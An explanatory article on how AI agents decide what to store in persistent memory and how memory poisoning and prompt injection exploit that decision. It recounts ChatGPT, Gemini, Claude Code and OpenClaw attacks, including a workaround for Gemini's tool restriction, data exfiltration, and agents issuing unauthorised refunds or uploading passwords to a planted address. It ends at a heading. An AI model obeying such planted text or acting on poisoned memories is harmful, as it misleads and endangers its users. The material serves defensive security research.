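# How AI agents decide what to remember, and how manipulated inputs corrupt that decision

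## How an agent's memory is written and who can influence the decision

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching the web, reading documents, sending messages or running code, and chooses each step based on the results so far. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, its context window, and the contents are lost when the session ends. Persistent memory is information the agent saves in one session and reads in later ones, usually as short notes in a database, outside the model's weights (the numbers set by training). In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, Du (2026) credits this kind of memory with turning a text generator that retains nothing between sessions into a system that adapts.

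*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of notes an agent can keep: facts about the user or the world, records of past actions and how they turned out, and procedures that the agent can load and follow again.

### From a web page to a stored note

Suppose an employee in a small firm's purchasing office asks an AI assistant to look for a new packaging supplier, and the assistant opens one supplier's web page. This page is the observation. Most of its text, such as menus, slogans and a list of trade fairs, has no later use. In the extraction step, a language model reads the page and writes candidate memories, which are short statements that make sense on their own, such as "The supplier delivers within five days," "The supplier holds a food-safety certificate," and "The supplier gives a discount on large orders." A write gate, the rule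 that decides whether a candidate enters memory, admits some of these and drops the others. The memory system stores each admitted memory with an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

Three months later, another employee asks where to order food containers. The system computes an embedding of the question, retrieves the notes with the closest embeddings, and adds them to the context window with the question. Based on these notes, the model recommends the supplier with the certificate. The claim about the certificate came from the supplier's own advertising, but nobody has the web page open anymore, and the model receives the claim as prior knowledge.

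*ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) formalizes the first half of this sequence. At each step the agent observes a context, a memory writer extracts candidate facts from it, and a gate assigns each candidate a 1 (store) or a 0 (discard). *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) allows a third result, in which the candidate updates an older note that it supersedes. Many systems have no separate gate, and the language model that extracts the candidates also decides which to keep.

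An agent seldom stores a copy of what it read. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes how mem0, an open-source memory layer, looks up related older memories and shows them to a language model along with the new messages. The model then writes new memories from both. In one run over a standard set of long conversations, the model wrote 967 memories in its own words from 2,795 turns of dialogue. An error in an old memory can therefore pass into a new one, which may carry no trace of where the claim started.

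Memory writes also have different triggers. Dash and colleagues describe four channels and identify what triggers each one and what determines its content. A direct instruction to remember something both triggers the write and determines its content. A standing policy in the system prompt, the developer's fixed instructions to the model, leaves the content to the model's judgement. When the context window fills up or the session closes, many agents compress the history into a summary, which can include anything in the window. Some agents also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. The supplier's page could enter memory by any of these routes, including ones the employee never asked for.

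### Storing too much and storing too little

An agent could avoid deciding what to remember by keeping everything. Disk space is cheap, but the extra records make retrieval harder. *Learning What to Retain* (2026), which proposes a gate for groups of cooperating agents, gives the usual reason: redundant records crowd the store and dilute search results. *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (2026) isolates the effect by holding the relevant evidence fixed while adding irrelevant memory. The agent can then have more trouble finding the right note, picking it out and checking it, and may use up its allowed searches in the process.

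Retrieving more notes per question helps only up to a point. In *Memory Makes the Difference* (2026), answer accuracy generally rose with the number of memories in the prompt, then fell as less relevant ones distracted the model. Language models are poor at ignoring irrelevant memories. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) tested whether people and models recognise when a stored preference is irrelevant to a request. People did so 86% of the time in one configuration, compared with between 6% and 38% for the models.

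Storing too little also does damage, and nothing later in the pipeline can repair it. *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) compares two versions of a question-answering pipeline that differ only in what they store. One stores verbatim pieces of conversation, and the other stores facts that a language model extracted from them. The verbatim version answered 43.9% of questions correctly on one benchmark, against 28.0% for the extracted facts, and 67.4% against 45.4% on another. Extraction drops qualifiers, turning "Five days, for orders placed before noon" into "delivers within five days". With verbatim storage, however, the model was worse at declining questions that the conversation could not answer.

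He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Tax*, found a similar pattern when they compared eleven memory systems with plain retrieval from the raw history. On the LongMemEval-S benchmark, all eleven scored below the better version of that baseline with each of three language models, though some systems did gain on harder benchmarks. A partial memory can even be worse than none. Under a tight storage budget, the memory writer in *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) kept eye-catching but irrelevant details and dropped the dull rule that determined the answer. The model then repeated a wrong value in up to 39% of trials, whereas with an empty memory it always declined to answer.

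These results may support keeping the whole record of a private, honest conversation. However, He et al. caution that simple keyword search already answers more than half the questions on some of these benchmarks, so elaborate memory has little room to help. The histories also contain nothing meant to mislead the agent. An agent that reads the open web collects statements from people who want it to believe them, and a complete record keeps the false ones along with the true.

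### The two errors of a write gate

A write gate can admit false claims or reject true ones. Zhang and Li measure these errors with admission precision, the share of admitted facts that are correct, and admission recall, the share of correct candidates that the gate admits. A gate can get perfect recall by storing everything, including every falsehood, or avoid admitting falsehoods by storing nothing, which makes it useless because it also rejects every true claim.

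An agent that stores a falsehood may act on it many times. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent reliably solved without memory but failed with it, and traced 52% of the failures to a memory item that the agent had followed, most often a wrong one. When an agent wrongly rejects a true fact, the error is harder to notice. The purchasing assistant, for example, tells the employee that it knows of no certified supplier.

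A gate that admits fewer false facts tends to reject more true ones. Zhang and Li planted false details in real conversations. Their gate reduced the false share of admitted facts from 50% to 34%, but it admitted only 58% of the true ones. In *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence*, Zahn and Chana (2026) move rejected items to an archive, from which the system can promote them later. This reduces the harm of rejecting a true fact but does nothing about false facts that were admitted.

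Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured precision with labels that mark whether a candidate deserved a place in memory, not whether it was true. Storing a correct but useless statement therefore counts as a mistake. A gate can score well on such labels and still have no defence against a plausible lie.

### The signals, and who sets them

Most gates have the same general form. They compute a score for each candidate and store it if the score reaches a threshold. With several signals, each scaled from 0 to 1, the score is usually a weighted sum:

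S(m) = w₁s₁(m) + w₂s₂(m) + … ; store m if S(m) ≥ θ

Here m is the candidate, each s is a signal, the weights w add up to 1, and θ is the threshold. Raising θ increases precision but lowers recall. The security of the gate depends on who sets the value of each signal, which the formula doesn't show. It may be the agent, the environment, the source, or whoever wrote the text. The source and the writer can differ. On a marketplace site, for example, the source is the marketplace, but any seller or customer may have written the text.

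Importance is a judgement of how useful the candidate will be later. A language model normally makes this judgement, so the agent sets the value, but it bases that value on text somebody else wrote. Dash and colleagues point out that instructions to the model are often as loose as "save relevant or important information", and that models treat repetition as a mark of importance when they summarise. Whoever writes the text can therefore make a point seem more important by repeating it.

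Novelty measures how much the candidate differs from what is already in memory. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues compute it as one minus the highest cosine similarity, a measure of closeness, between the candidate's embedding and any stored one. The calculation is mechanical, and the writer controls one of its two inputs, the candidate. A certificate that nobody has mentioned before is novel whether or not it exists. Zhang and Li illustrate the general problem with a graduation year. The wrong year is as novel, recent and relevant as the right one, so a gate that uses only those signals cannot distinguish them.

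Surprise measures how badly the system predicted an observation, either as prediction error or as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that observation. An event with a probability of one in a hundred has a surprise of about 4.6, using natural logarithms. Surprise differs from novelty because an ordinary delivery time may be new to the memory store and still match the model's prediction. The agent makes the prediction, but the observation comes from the environment. If the observation is text, its writer can raise surprise by saying something improbable, and false statements are often improbable because they are false.

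Outcome feedback is a judgement of whether an action succeeded. If the boxes arrive on time, the experience of ordering them is worth keeping. A false message can't change when the boxes arrived, but the agent rarely observes the delivery itself. It relies on a confirmation message from the supplier, a user's rating, or another model's verdict on the exchange, so whoever produces that report controls the feedback.

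Source reliability is an estimate of how likely a source's claims are to be true. Zahn and Chana base it on records such as verification status, past accuracy and institutional standing. Its main advantage is that clever wording cannot change those records. Whoever keeps the records controls the signal, but the source also has some control because it can build up a good history and then abuse it. A false statement on a reputable site also benefits from the site's standing.

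Suppose the gate gives reliability a weight of 0.6 and importance and novelty 0.2 each, with a threshold of 0.55. The unknown supplier has a reliability of 0.3, and its claim scores 0.8 for importance and 0.9 for novelty. The total is 0.52, so the gate rejects the claim. If the supplier rewrites the page so that importance and novelty both reach 1, the total rises to 0.58 and the gate accepts the claim, even though reliability is still 0.3. With a weighted sum, a writer can offset low reliability by raising the scores it controls.

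### Memory poisoning and its three stages

Memory poisoning means causing an agent to store false or harmful content that affects its later behaviour. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) reports that OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software security risks, similarly defines it as persistent corruption of memory that influences future decisions. A model that misreads a page and stores its mistake does similar harm without any attacker.

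In prompt injection, a related and better-known attack, the model treats text inside a document or message as an instruction, and the effect lasts only while that text is in the context window. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how corrupted memory differs, using an email that misstates where a user wants invoices sent. An agent without memory may misdirect one invoice, but an agent that stores the statement as a preference may misdirect every later one, long after the email has left its context. The attacker also needs no access to the database. Dash and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot read or edit the memory or pose as the user, and who only places text where the agent will come across it. The text can look like an ordinary fact and need not contain a command. In *MemPoison*'s tests (2026), content that arrived through tools or other agents corrupted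 answers more often than content typed in by the user.

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates an attack's success into three stages. Writing succeeds if the attacker's meaning survives in memory, even if the wording changes. Retrieval succeeds if a later question on the expected subject brings that note back. Utilisation succeeds if the note then changes what the agent says or does. In the false food-safety certificate example, all three stages succeed if the assistant stores the note, retrieves it for the question about food containers, and recommends the supplier because of it.

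Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. Zang and colleagues found that, averaged over four attacks and four memory systems, changes meant to make planted text easier to retrieve lowered the rate at which it was written to memory from 59.4% to 47.3%. The memory writer's rephrasing also lowered the retrieval rate, from 93.1% for the original text to 77.9% for the stored version. Harmless memories can also fail at the last stage, when the agent should act on what it retrieved. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), an agent retrieved the correct value in 55 test episodes but acted on it in only 30.

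Published attack rates measure different stages of an attack, sometimes under the same name. Dash and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the share of attempts that leave the content in memory, and "retrieval success rate" for the share of those written entries that later influence behaviour. Yang and colleagues use the first term for success within the session where the agent meets the text, and the second for retrieval in a later session, whether or not it affected the agent's behaviour. Such measures can differ widely. On OpenClaw, one of the two agents that Dash and colleagues tested, 34% of attempts reached memory on average and 17% of the written entries changed later behaviour, so roughly 6% of all attempts did both.

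Even results on the same measure depend on the test conditions. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), when the later question was close to the planted memory, one set of attacks succeeded from start to finish in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases, depending on the model. When the question was distant, the rate was 0.0% to 1.0%. The amount of honest material in memory also matters. Yang and colleagues found that one system's retrieval of planted content fell from 55.66% to 7.94% when memory already held about fifty ordinary conversations. We therefore can't rank two attacks, or two memory systems, because one study reports a rate of 70% and another reports 30%. Differences within a single study, where the stage, questions and memory contents stay the same, are much safer to interpret.

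## Planted memories in commercial assistants

OpenAI added a memory feature to its assistant ChatGPT in 2024 and switched it on by default. The language model saves a memory by calling a tool, a function that software outside the model runs. The software then adds all saved memories to the instructions at the start of each new conversation. The model is the write gate because it decides when to call the tool, based on whether the user appears to have asked it to remember something. An attacker therefore has to make a request inside a document or web page look like the user's own.

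### ChatGPT and Gemini

The security researcher Johann Rehberger tested ChatGPT's new memory feature and described the results in a blog post, Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* (2024). When a conversation drew on a Google document that contained instructions, ChatGPT stored each item on the document's list as a separate memory and used the memories in a new conversation. An uploaded image could have the same effect. Web pages were harder to use because ChatGPT at first refused to call the memory tool while browsing, and Rehberger's workarounds worked only some of the time. He concluded that OpenAI relied on the model to spot such requests and had no fixed rule that blocked the tool once outside text had entered the conversation. He could plant dozens of false memories at once or delete all the real ones, and the user saw only a short notice that memory had changed.

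Rehberger reported this to OpenAI in May 2024. The company closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability.

In June Rehberger sent OpenAI a more damaging demonstration, which he describes in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. ChatGPT read a website and stored an instruction from it, rather than a false fact. In every later conversation, the ChatGPT app for Mac followed the instruction and sent the user's messages and its own replies to a server that Rehberger controlled. The attack worked because outside text could write to memory and the app had a known flaw that let it send data to other people's servers. OpenAI fixed the flaw in the app in September 2024, but websites and documents could still plant memories, as Rehberger pointed out when he published.

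The security company Tenable found another way to plant memories that December. ChatGPT now used a separate model, SearchGPT, to read web pages, and SearchGPT had no access to the user's memories. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, an attacker could get past this separation by posting a comment under a legitimate news article or blog post. SearchGPT repeated the comment's instructions in its answer, and ChatGPT followed them because they came from its own search tool. Tenable's advisory, whose timeline ends in March 2025, lists no fix.

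Google's assistant Gemini had a stricter rule and generally did not call sensitive tools, including the memory tool, while processing untrusted text. Rehberger's next report, Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (2025), describes how he got around the rule with a document he asked Gemini to summarise. Hidden text in the document shaped the summary, which ended with an innocent-looking question, and told Gemini to treat the user's answer as a request to save the document's claims. The rule kept Gemini from saving anything until the user answered, but Gemini then stored that the user was 102 years old and believed the earth to be flat. When Rehberger later asked about his age, Gemini gave the false one.

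Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low, and left open whether it would fix the problem. The low rating has some basis, because the user has to open a malicious document and continue the conversation, and Gemini displays a notice with a link to the saved information. Rehberger accepted that such attacks might be infrequent, but argued that false information stored by an assistant could still affect its user significantly. He recommended that assistants ask for explicit confirmation before they save a memory.

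### Companies that plant recommendations

Rehberger and Tenable demonstrated what an attacker could do, while Microsoft (2026) found businesses trying to plant memories for their own benefit. Its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and identified 50 different prompts designed to plant a promotional memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance.

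Most of the prompts were behind buttons on company websites that offered an AI summary of the page. Clicking one opened the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, which contained a request for the summary and another to remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also included requests to store whole passages of marketing copy. Microsoft describes links to several assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and its own Copilot.

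This text arrives where the user normally types, so it is more reasonable for the assistant to trust it than it was to trust the text in Rehberger's tests. A rule against saving memories from outside documents would not stop it. The user clicked the button to get a summary and probably never read the rest of the prompt.

The senders Microsoft found were all real companies rather than criminals, and one sold security products. Free software for building the buttons was already available and was advertised as a way to get cited by AI assistants. The security writer Bruce Schneier compares the practice to search-engine optimisation, which means getting a website to rank highly in search results. In Schneier (2026), *Manipulating AI Summarization Features*, he predicts that the practice will become big business.

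The report has less evidence about what happened after users clicked. Microsoft counted attempts and says their effect varied between assistants and over time. Its demonstration of a stored memory uses a fictional website, and its example of a finance chief who signs a large contract because of a biased recommendation is hypothetical. Microsoft says Copilot's protections include filters for known attack patterns, a separation between user instructions and outside content, and a page where users can inspect their memories. It also says that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

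Microsoft also warns that if a company plants a memory that a website is trustworthy, the assistant may come to trust the site's comments and forum posts too, which anyone can write.

### MemoryTrap and the memory files of Claude Code

In 2026 Cisco disclosed MemoryTrap, an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code keeps notes about each project in files on the user's computer. Unlike in the earlier cases, the language model did not decide to save the planted text.

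In the demonstration, a user asks Claude Code to set up a project downloaded from the internet and agrees when it offers to install the software packages the project needs. One package contains a script that runs during installation and overwrites the memory files of every project on the computer. The version of Claude Code that Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of such a file into its system prompt. It treated these lines as the user's own instructions because of the file's location, and had no record of who had written them.

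Cisco's researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a certain phrase, and Claude Code followed it each time. They then planted bad security advice and asked where to keep an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to a service. The agent recommended writing the key into the project's shared source code, gave no warning, and offered to create the files.

This attack needs more access than the earlier ones. A script that can overwrite memory files can also run other harmful code, and Cisco acknowledges that malicious installation scripts are an old problem. The script also changed a settings file, which let it add text to every prompt, so the lasting effect did not come from memory alone. Unlike ordinary malware, the altered memory files let the attacker influence the programmer through an assistant the programmer already trusted.

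Anthropic's fix, in version 2.1.50, removed user memories from the system prompt, which gave them less authority over the model. The company did not commit to stopping scripts from editing the files. It told Cisco that it fully trusts the computer's user and any script running under that user's account, and that users are responsible for checking what they install. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a Cisco researcher who helps lead OWASP's work on memory poisoning calls the change the right fix for this route, but asks how many other agents still trust their stored notes by default.

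Cisco's Idan Habler argues in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* that one poisoned memory can reach other users and agents. That is plausible wherever agents share memory, but Cisco's published demonstration covers only the projects on a single user's computer.

### Planted facts and planted contacts in OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a personal assistant that runs on its owner's computer and can use the owner's files, email and payment accounts. It loads a set of text files at the start of each session and edits them as it learns. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, sort this material into three groups. Knowledge consists of facts and habits. Identity includes the agent's persona and rules, and the owner's profile, which contains trusted contacts and addresses. Capability consists of skills, which are add-on instructions and programs.

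The researchers ran a live copy of OpenClaw with real email and file access, and with the payment service Stripe in test mode. They used four language models current in early 2026 and wrote twelve scenarios that ended in harm, such as unauthorised refunds or a passport scan emailed to a stranger. They ran each model through 12 cases with nothing planted and 76 with planted material, and averaged the results over five runs. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action without first asking for confirmation.

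| Planted material | Average | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Knowledge | 74.4% | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
| Identity | 64.3% | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Capability | 68.3% | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

In half of the cases in the Knowledge row, the false fact was in the current conversation and never entered persistent memory. The published figures imply an average of about 79% for the cases where the false fact did enter persistent memory. The Identity row combines planted contacts with changes to the agent's persona and rules, so it gives no separate rate for contacts.

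The success of planting also depends on how the material reaches the agent. The researchers sent their requests over Telegram, a messaging service that owners use to talk to OpenClaw, so the agent had reason to think that its owner was asking. It saved or accepted planted facts in 87.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. In Dash and colleagues' tests, where the attacker could not pose as the owner, only 34% of attempts reached OpenClaw's memory.

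Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference between facts and contacts with two cases. In one, they planted a false record that the owner regularly issued a batch of refunds. When a later message asked for the usual refunds, the agent paid them without checking, although it had asked for confirmation without the planted record. In the other, they saved their own web address as the owner's backup location. When a later message asked the agent to back up its settings, it uploaded the owner's passwords and access keys to that address. The agent still identified the material as sensitive, but treated the destination as approved by the owner.

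An agent could have caught the first lie by looking at the payment records, which would show no such habit. It could not have checked the second this way, because whether an address is the owner's chosen backup location depends on what the owner wants, and no outside record contains that. Testing whether the address works does not help, since an attacker's address works too. A new address is not suspicious either, because people change suppliers, banks and backup services all the time. Only the owner can confirm the address, preferably over a channel the attacker cannot use.

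The same applies to the memories in Microsoft's report. If a supplier claims to hold a food-safety certificate, the purchasing assistant could check with the body that issues it. If the assistant remembers that the firm prefers this supplier, it can check that only by asking someone at the firm. A planted preference also affects more decisions, because it can determine which later claims the assistant believes.

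Identity attacks were harder to check, but with all four models OpenClaw accepted them less often than planted facts, and their average success rate was lower.

Wang and colleagues then tried several defences. The best was a checklist for the agent to go through before acting. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it cut the success rate of Knowledge attacks from 89.2% to 17.5% and of Identity attacks from 85.4% to 9.2%. Capability attacks still succeeded 63.8% of the time, because programs hidden in a skill run without the model reading them. The researchers also told the agent to wait for the owner's approval before changing its Knowledge and Identity files. Successful plantings fell from 87% to 5% on average, but the share of legitimate updates that went through fell from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%. This is an extreme case of the trade-off between a write gate's two errors, since the instruction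 blocked most changes to these files, whether planted or legitimate.

### How widely anyone uses the technique

In November 2026, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, said that memory poisoning was still mainly a research demonstration and that attackers did not yet use it broadly (O'Flaherty, 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*).

In August the security company Forcepoint published a scenario in which hidden text on a travel page plants a fake booking service in an assistant's memory, and the assistant recommends the service a month later when a flight is cancelled. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* explains that this was a proof of concept Forcepoint built itself. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* adds that some high success rates in published research come from idealised conditions, and that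 few studies have tested realistic deployments.

The 31 companies in Microsoft's report do not contradict Kasabji if "attackers" means criminals. They wanted customers, and many may have seen the buttons as marketing. Their method is still memory poisoning, because it changes what an assistant recommends without the user's knowledge. In these accounts, businesses already plant memories to promote themselves, but theft and sabotage took place only in researchers' tests. Reflectiz's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* says that the company found such buttons in use after Microsoft's report, although Reflectiz has a commercial interest in the problem.

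These reports don't establish how often planting happens. Microsoft looked at links in email, so it would have missed buttons that appeared only on websites. It also doesn't say how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the memory, or how many later answers changed. Victims are unlikely to supply the missing data, because a user who gets a biased recommendation has little reason to connect it with a button clicked months earlier, and may never open the page that lists saved memories.

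Secondary records can introduce errors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. The AI-generated summary in its entry *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) mentions over 50 companies, but Microsoft had counted about 50 prompts from 31 companies.

The failure rate is just as hard to establish. Researchers mostly publish attacks that work, though Rehberger was unusually open about his failed attempts. A company's link looks the same whether its prompt succeeded or failed. Controlled tests can count failures because the experimenters know every item they planted. Yang and colleagues found large differences between memory systems in how often planted content resurfaced and changed behaviour, so a successful attack on one assistant is poor evidence of how often it would work on another.

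## Agents in which a language model judges what is worth storing

Tests of a commercial assistant usually show only whether planted text ended up in its memory. With open-source memory systems, researchers can follow each step as the system decides what to store, and can repeat an attack hundreds of times. Most studies of these systems include Mem0.

### Mem0's extract-and-update design

In its original design, Mem0 called a language model twice. In the first call, the model picked out the salient facts from the latest part of the conversation. The software then looked up the stored memories most similar to each fact, and in the second call the model decided what to do with the fact. *SAGE* (Wang, Brahma and Henao, 2026) lists four options. ADD stores the fact as a new memory, UPDATE merges it into an existing one, DELETE removes an existing memory, and NOOP ("no operation") leaves the memories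 unchanged.

Suppose the purchasing assistant already remembers that a supplier delivers within five days. If the supplier's page now promises three days, the model should choose UPDATE. If the page still says five days, the model should choose NOOP. If the page lists a certificate that is not in memory, the model should choose ADD.

Under this design, a planted statement could add a falsehood and also lead the model to overwrite or delete a correct memory. Honest conversations caused similar losses. In April 2026 Mem0 switched to a single call that only adds memories. Mem0's *The token efficient memory algorithm* explains that the second call was slow, and that overwriting and deleting had sometimes destroyed details that mattered later. The company reports that its score on the LongMemEval benchmark rose from 67.8 to 94.4, but the figures come from its managed service and the release also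 changed retrieval, so they don't isolate the effect of the new write rule. A planted claim can no longer erase a true one, but both now stay in memory, and the agent may retrieve either.

### A-MAC's five factors

Zhang and colleagues wanted developers to be able to inspect how an agent decides what to store. Their system, A-MAC, makes that decision using a weighted sum of five factors. Only one of them, future utility, needs a language model.

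Zhang and colleagues tested A-MAC on conversations from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long dialogues, using labels that marked which candidates were worth storing. The full system scored 0.583 on F1, which combines precision and recall. The last column gives the F1 score when they removed one factor.

| Factor | How A-MAC scores it | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Future utility | A model rates whether the fact is actionable, likely to come up again, or a lasting preference | 0.560 |
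| Factual confidence | Word overlap with earlier turns of the conversation | 0.568 |
| Novelty | One minus the highest similarity to a stored memory | 0.555 |
| Recency | Halves about every 69 hours | 0.570 |
| Content type | Rules favour stable information, such as preferences, over passing states | 0.476 |

The best earlier system in the comparison was A-Mem, in which a language model writes keywords, tags and a summary for each note. It had an F1 of 0.541, admitting every candidate worth storing with a precision of 37.1%. A-MAC missed 2.8% of the candidates worth storing and raised precision to 41.7%, so more than half of what it stored still wasn't worth storing. A-MAC took 2,644 milliseconds per candidate, compared with A-Mem's 3,831, and its single model call accounted for nearly all of that time.

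The size of the quality gain is uncertain. For the same 225 test candidates, the paper also reports an F1 of 0.482 on personal conversations and 0.338 on professional ones. The F1 of a whole set must lie between those of its two parts, so the F1 of 0.583 can't come from the same decisions as these two scores.

### SAGE's novelty gate

A-MAC still calls a model for every candidate. SAGE calls one to make the write decision only when a candidate is neither clearly new nor clearly redundant. (SAGE-Mem, which judges trust, is a different system.)

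SAGE also measures novelty differently. Two candidates can be equally close to their nearest stored memory, although one lies among many similar memories and the other beside an isolated one. SAGE treats the first as less novel because more of the store supports it. It computes this support, s, from the cosine similarities c₁ to c_N between the candidate and all N stored memories:

s = (1/κ) · log[(e^(κc₁) + e^(κc₂) + … + e^(κc_N)) / N]

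novelty = (1 − s) / 2

κ controls how strongly the closest memories dominate the average, and SAGE recalculates it from how tightly the stored memories cluster. In a store with two memories and κ = 10, a candidate with a similarity of 0.8 to both has a novelty of 0.10. A candidate with a similarity of 0.8 to one and 0.2 to the other has a novelty of about 0.13. A-MAC's formula would give both candidates a novelty of 0.2.

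SAGE discards a candidate whose novelty is below a threshold. If the novelty is in a narrow band just above the threshold, a language model merges the candidate with an existing memory. SAGE stores any candidate above the band. With a threshold of 0.12 and a band 0.025 wide, SAGE would discard the first candidate in the example and send the second to the model. The threshold falls as the store becomes denser, because every candidate then looks less novel.

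Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with the older, two-call version of Mem0 on LoCoMo. With each of seven small open models, SAGE's answers overlapped more with the reference answers on average. With the largest Qwen model tested, SAGE scored 25.9 and Mem0 scored 24.1. SAGE may have done better partly because the small models handled Mem0's second call badly. In 79% of these calls, the smallest Llama model returned output that the software couldn't read.

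With GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, SAGE's advantage in quality disappeared. Mem0 scored 53.5 and SAGE 52.2 with a model acting as judge, and Mem0 led 42.7 to 35.4 on questions about time. But SAGE processed the conversations for $0.36 instead of $1.24, and in 15.7 minutes instead of 39.3. It made only 29% fewer model calls, because both systems still need a model to extract the facts.

### Why a false fact passes

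Neither evaluation included anyone who wanted to deceive the agent. Suppose two new suppliers publish the same sentence claiming to hold a food-safety certificate, but only one does. A-MAC would score both claims the same on all five factors. With equal weights and scores of 0.9 for utility, 1.0 for confidence, 0.8 for novelty, 1.0 for recency and 0.6 for type, each claim totals 0.86, above the threshold of 0.55 that Zhang and colleagues found best. Changing the weights or threshold would not make A-MAC admit the true claim and reject the false one.

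The factual confidence factor only compares a candidate memory with earlier text. It can detect a certificate that the memory writer made up, but if the supplier's page is part of the conversation history, a false claim copied from that page gets the highest score.

A novelty gate can even discard evidence that would confirm or correct a stored claim. Suppose the body that issues the certificates later confirms on its own website that the supplier holds one. The gate is likely to discard this confirmation as redundant because it closely resembles the stored claim, and the agent loses the information that two sources agree. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE may wrongly drop a distinct fact if its embedding is close to that of a stored memory. "The supplier holds a certificate" and "The supplier does not hold a certificate" share nearly all their words, so whichever the agent stores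 first may keep the other out of memory.

A language model that judges importance can at least reject claims that contradict what it learned in training, but that training is unlikely to cover the certificates of a small, new supplier.

### How often planted text reaches memory

*Hidden in Memory* tested six models on 700 pairs of a document and a false memory about the user. 500 of the false memories concerned things like preferences and beliefs, and 200 concerned actions an agent might take, such as how it handles files. The researchers refined a reusable text through automated trials and hid it in each document. In one arrangement, the assistant saved memories itself with a tool, as ChatGPT does. In the other, a separate memory manager processed the conversation and chose what to save, as Mem0 does. The table shows how often the false memory was stored.

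| Model | Preferences, own tool | Preferences, separate manager | Actions, own tool | Actions, separate manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |

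The separate manager stored fewer false memories in every case, but with four of the six models it still stored at least three quarters of the false preferences.

These rates depend heavily on the attack and on the software around the model. A cruder attack, which placed the false memory in a fake user review, reached GPT-5.5's memory only 4.2% of the time but DeepSeek's 79.0%. GPT-5.5 also stored fewer false memories when the researchers gave it setups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's. They then tried 25 attacks by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each. They had picked these attacks from ones that had already succeeded, which helps explain why Claude's result differs so much from the one in the table.

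Office assistants are similarly exposed. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent planted text to five memory agents through emails and calendar invitations, an attack they call GhostWriter. Each agent had first processed five days of simulated office work. Across 16 scenarios and four models, about 98% of attempts left the planted content in memory. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform incoming text before storing it, ever lost the planted content. The 98% average across five agents implies that the attack succeeded roughly 90% of the time or more against Mem0.

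Yang and colleagues measured a much lower rate for Mem0 with their benchmark, MemoryDojo, which adds an instruction to one tool result and then lets the agent work through a series of ordinary tasks. They ran its 155 series on five memory systems. In series that stayed within one kind of work, such as banking or travel, Mem0 stored at least part of the instruction in 60.75% of runs, while the other four systems stored it in about 98%. When the researchers optimised the text for each memory system, Mem0's rate rose to 77.42%.

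The gap between the two studies may reflect the type of text they tested, as well as their different models and scenarios. GhostWriter's main tests used false facts and polite requests, while MemoryDojo used instructions. A system built to extract facts is more likely to keep text that looks like a fact. *MemPoison* reports success rates of up to 0.95 for an attack designed for selective memory pipelines, so summarising and filtering alone do not reliably keep attacks out.

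The agent's rules for saving also affect whether an attack succeeds. Dash and colleagues attribute successful attacks through their four write channels to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data or keep track of where a statement came from. Two are in the prompts, which define what to save too loosely and include no instruction to consider the source when summarising. The other five are in the surrounding software, which usually has no check between the decision to save something and the write.

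Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 attack cases, which they ran on OpenClaw and on another agent, HERMES, with the same language model in both. HERMES stored the planted content in 66.67% of cases, nearly twice OpenClaw's 34.25%. The gap was widest for false facts that came without any instruction to save them, which HERMES stored 64.50% of the time and OpenClaw 8.33%. HERMES has a looser policy on what to save. It also summarises its memory when it reaches 2,200 characters, and an attacker's text can easily help fill that space.

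### From stored text to changed behaviour

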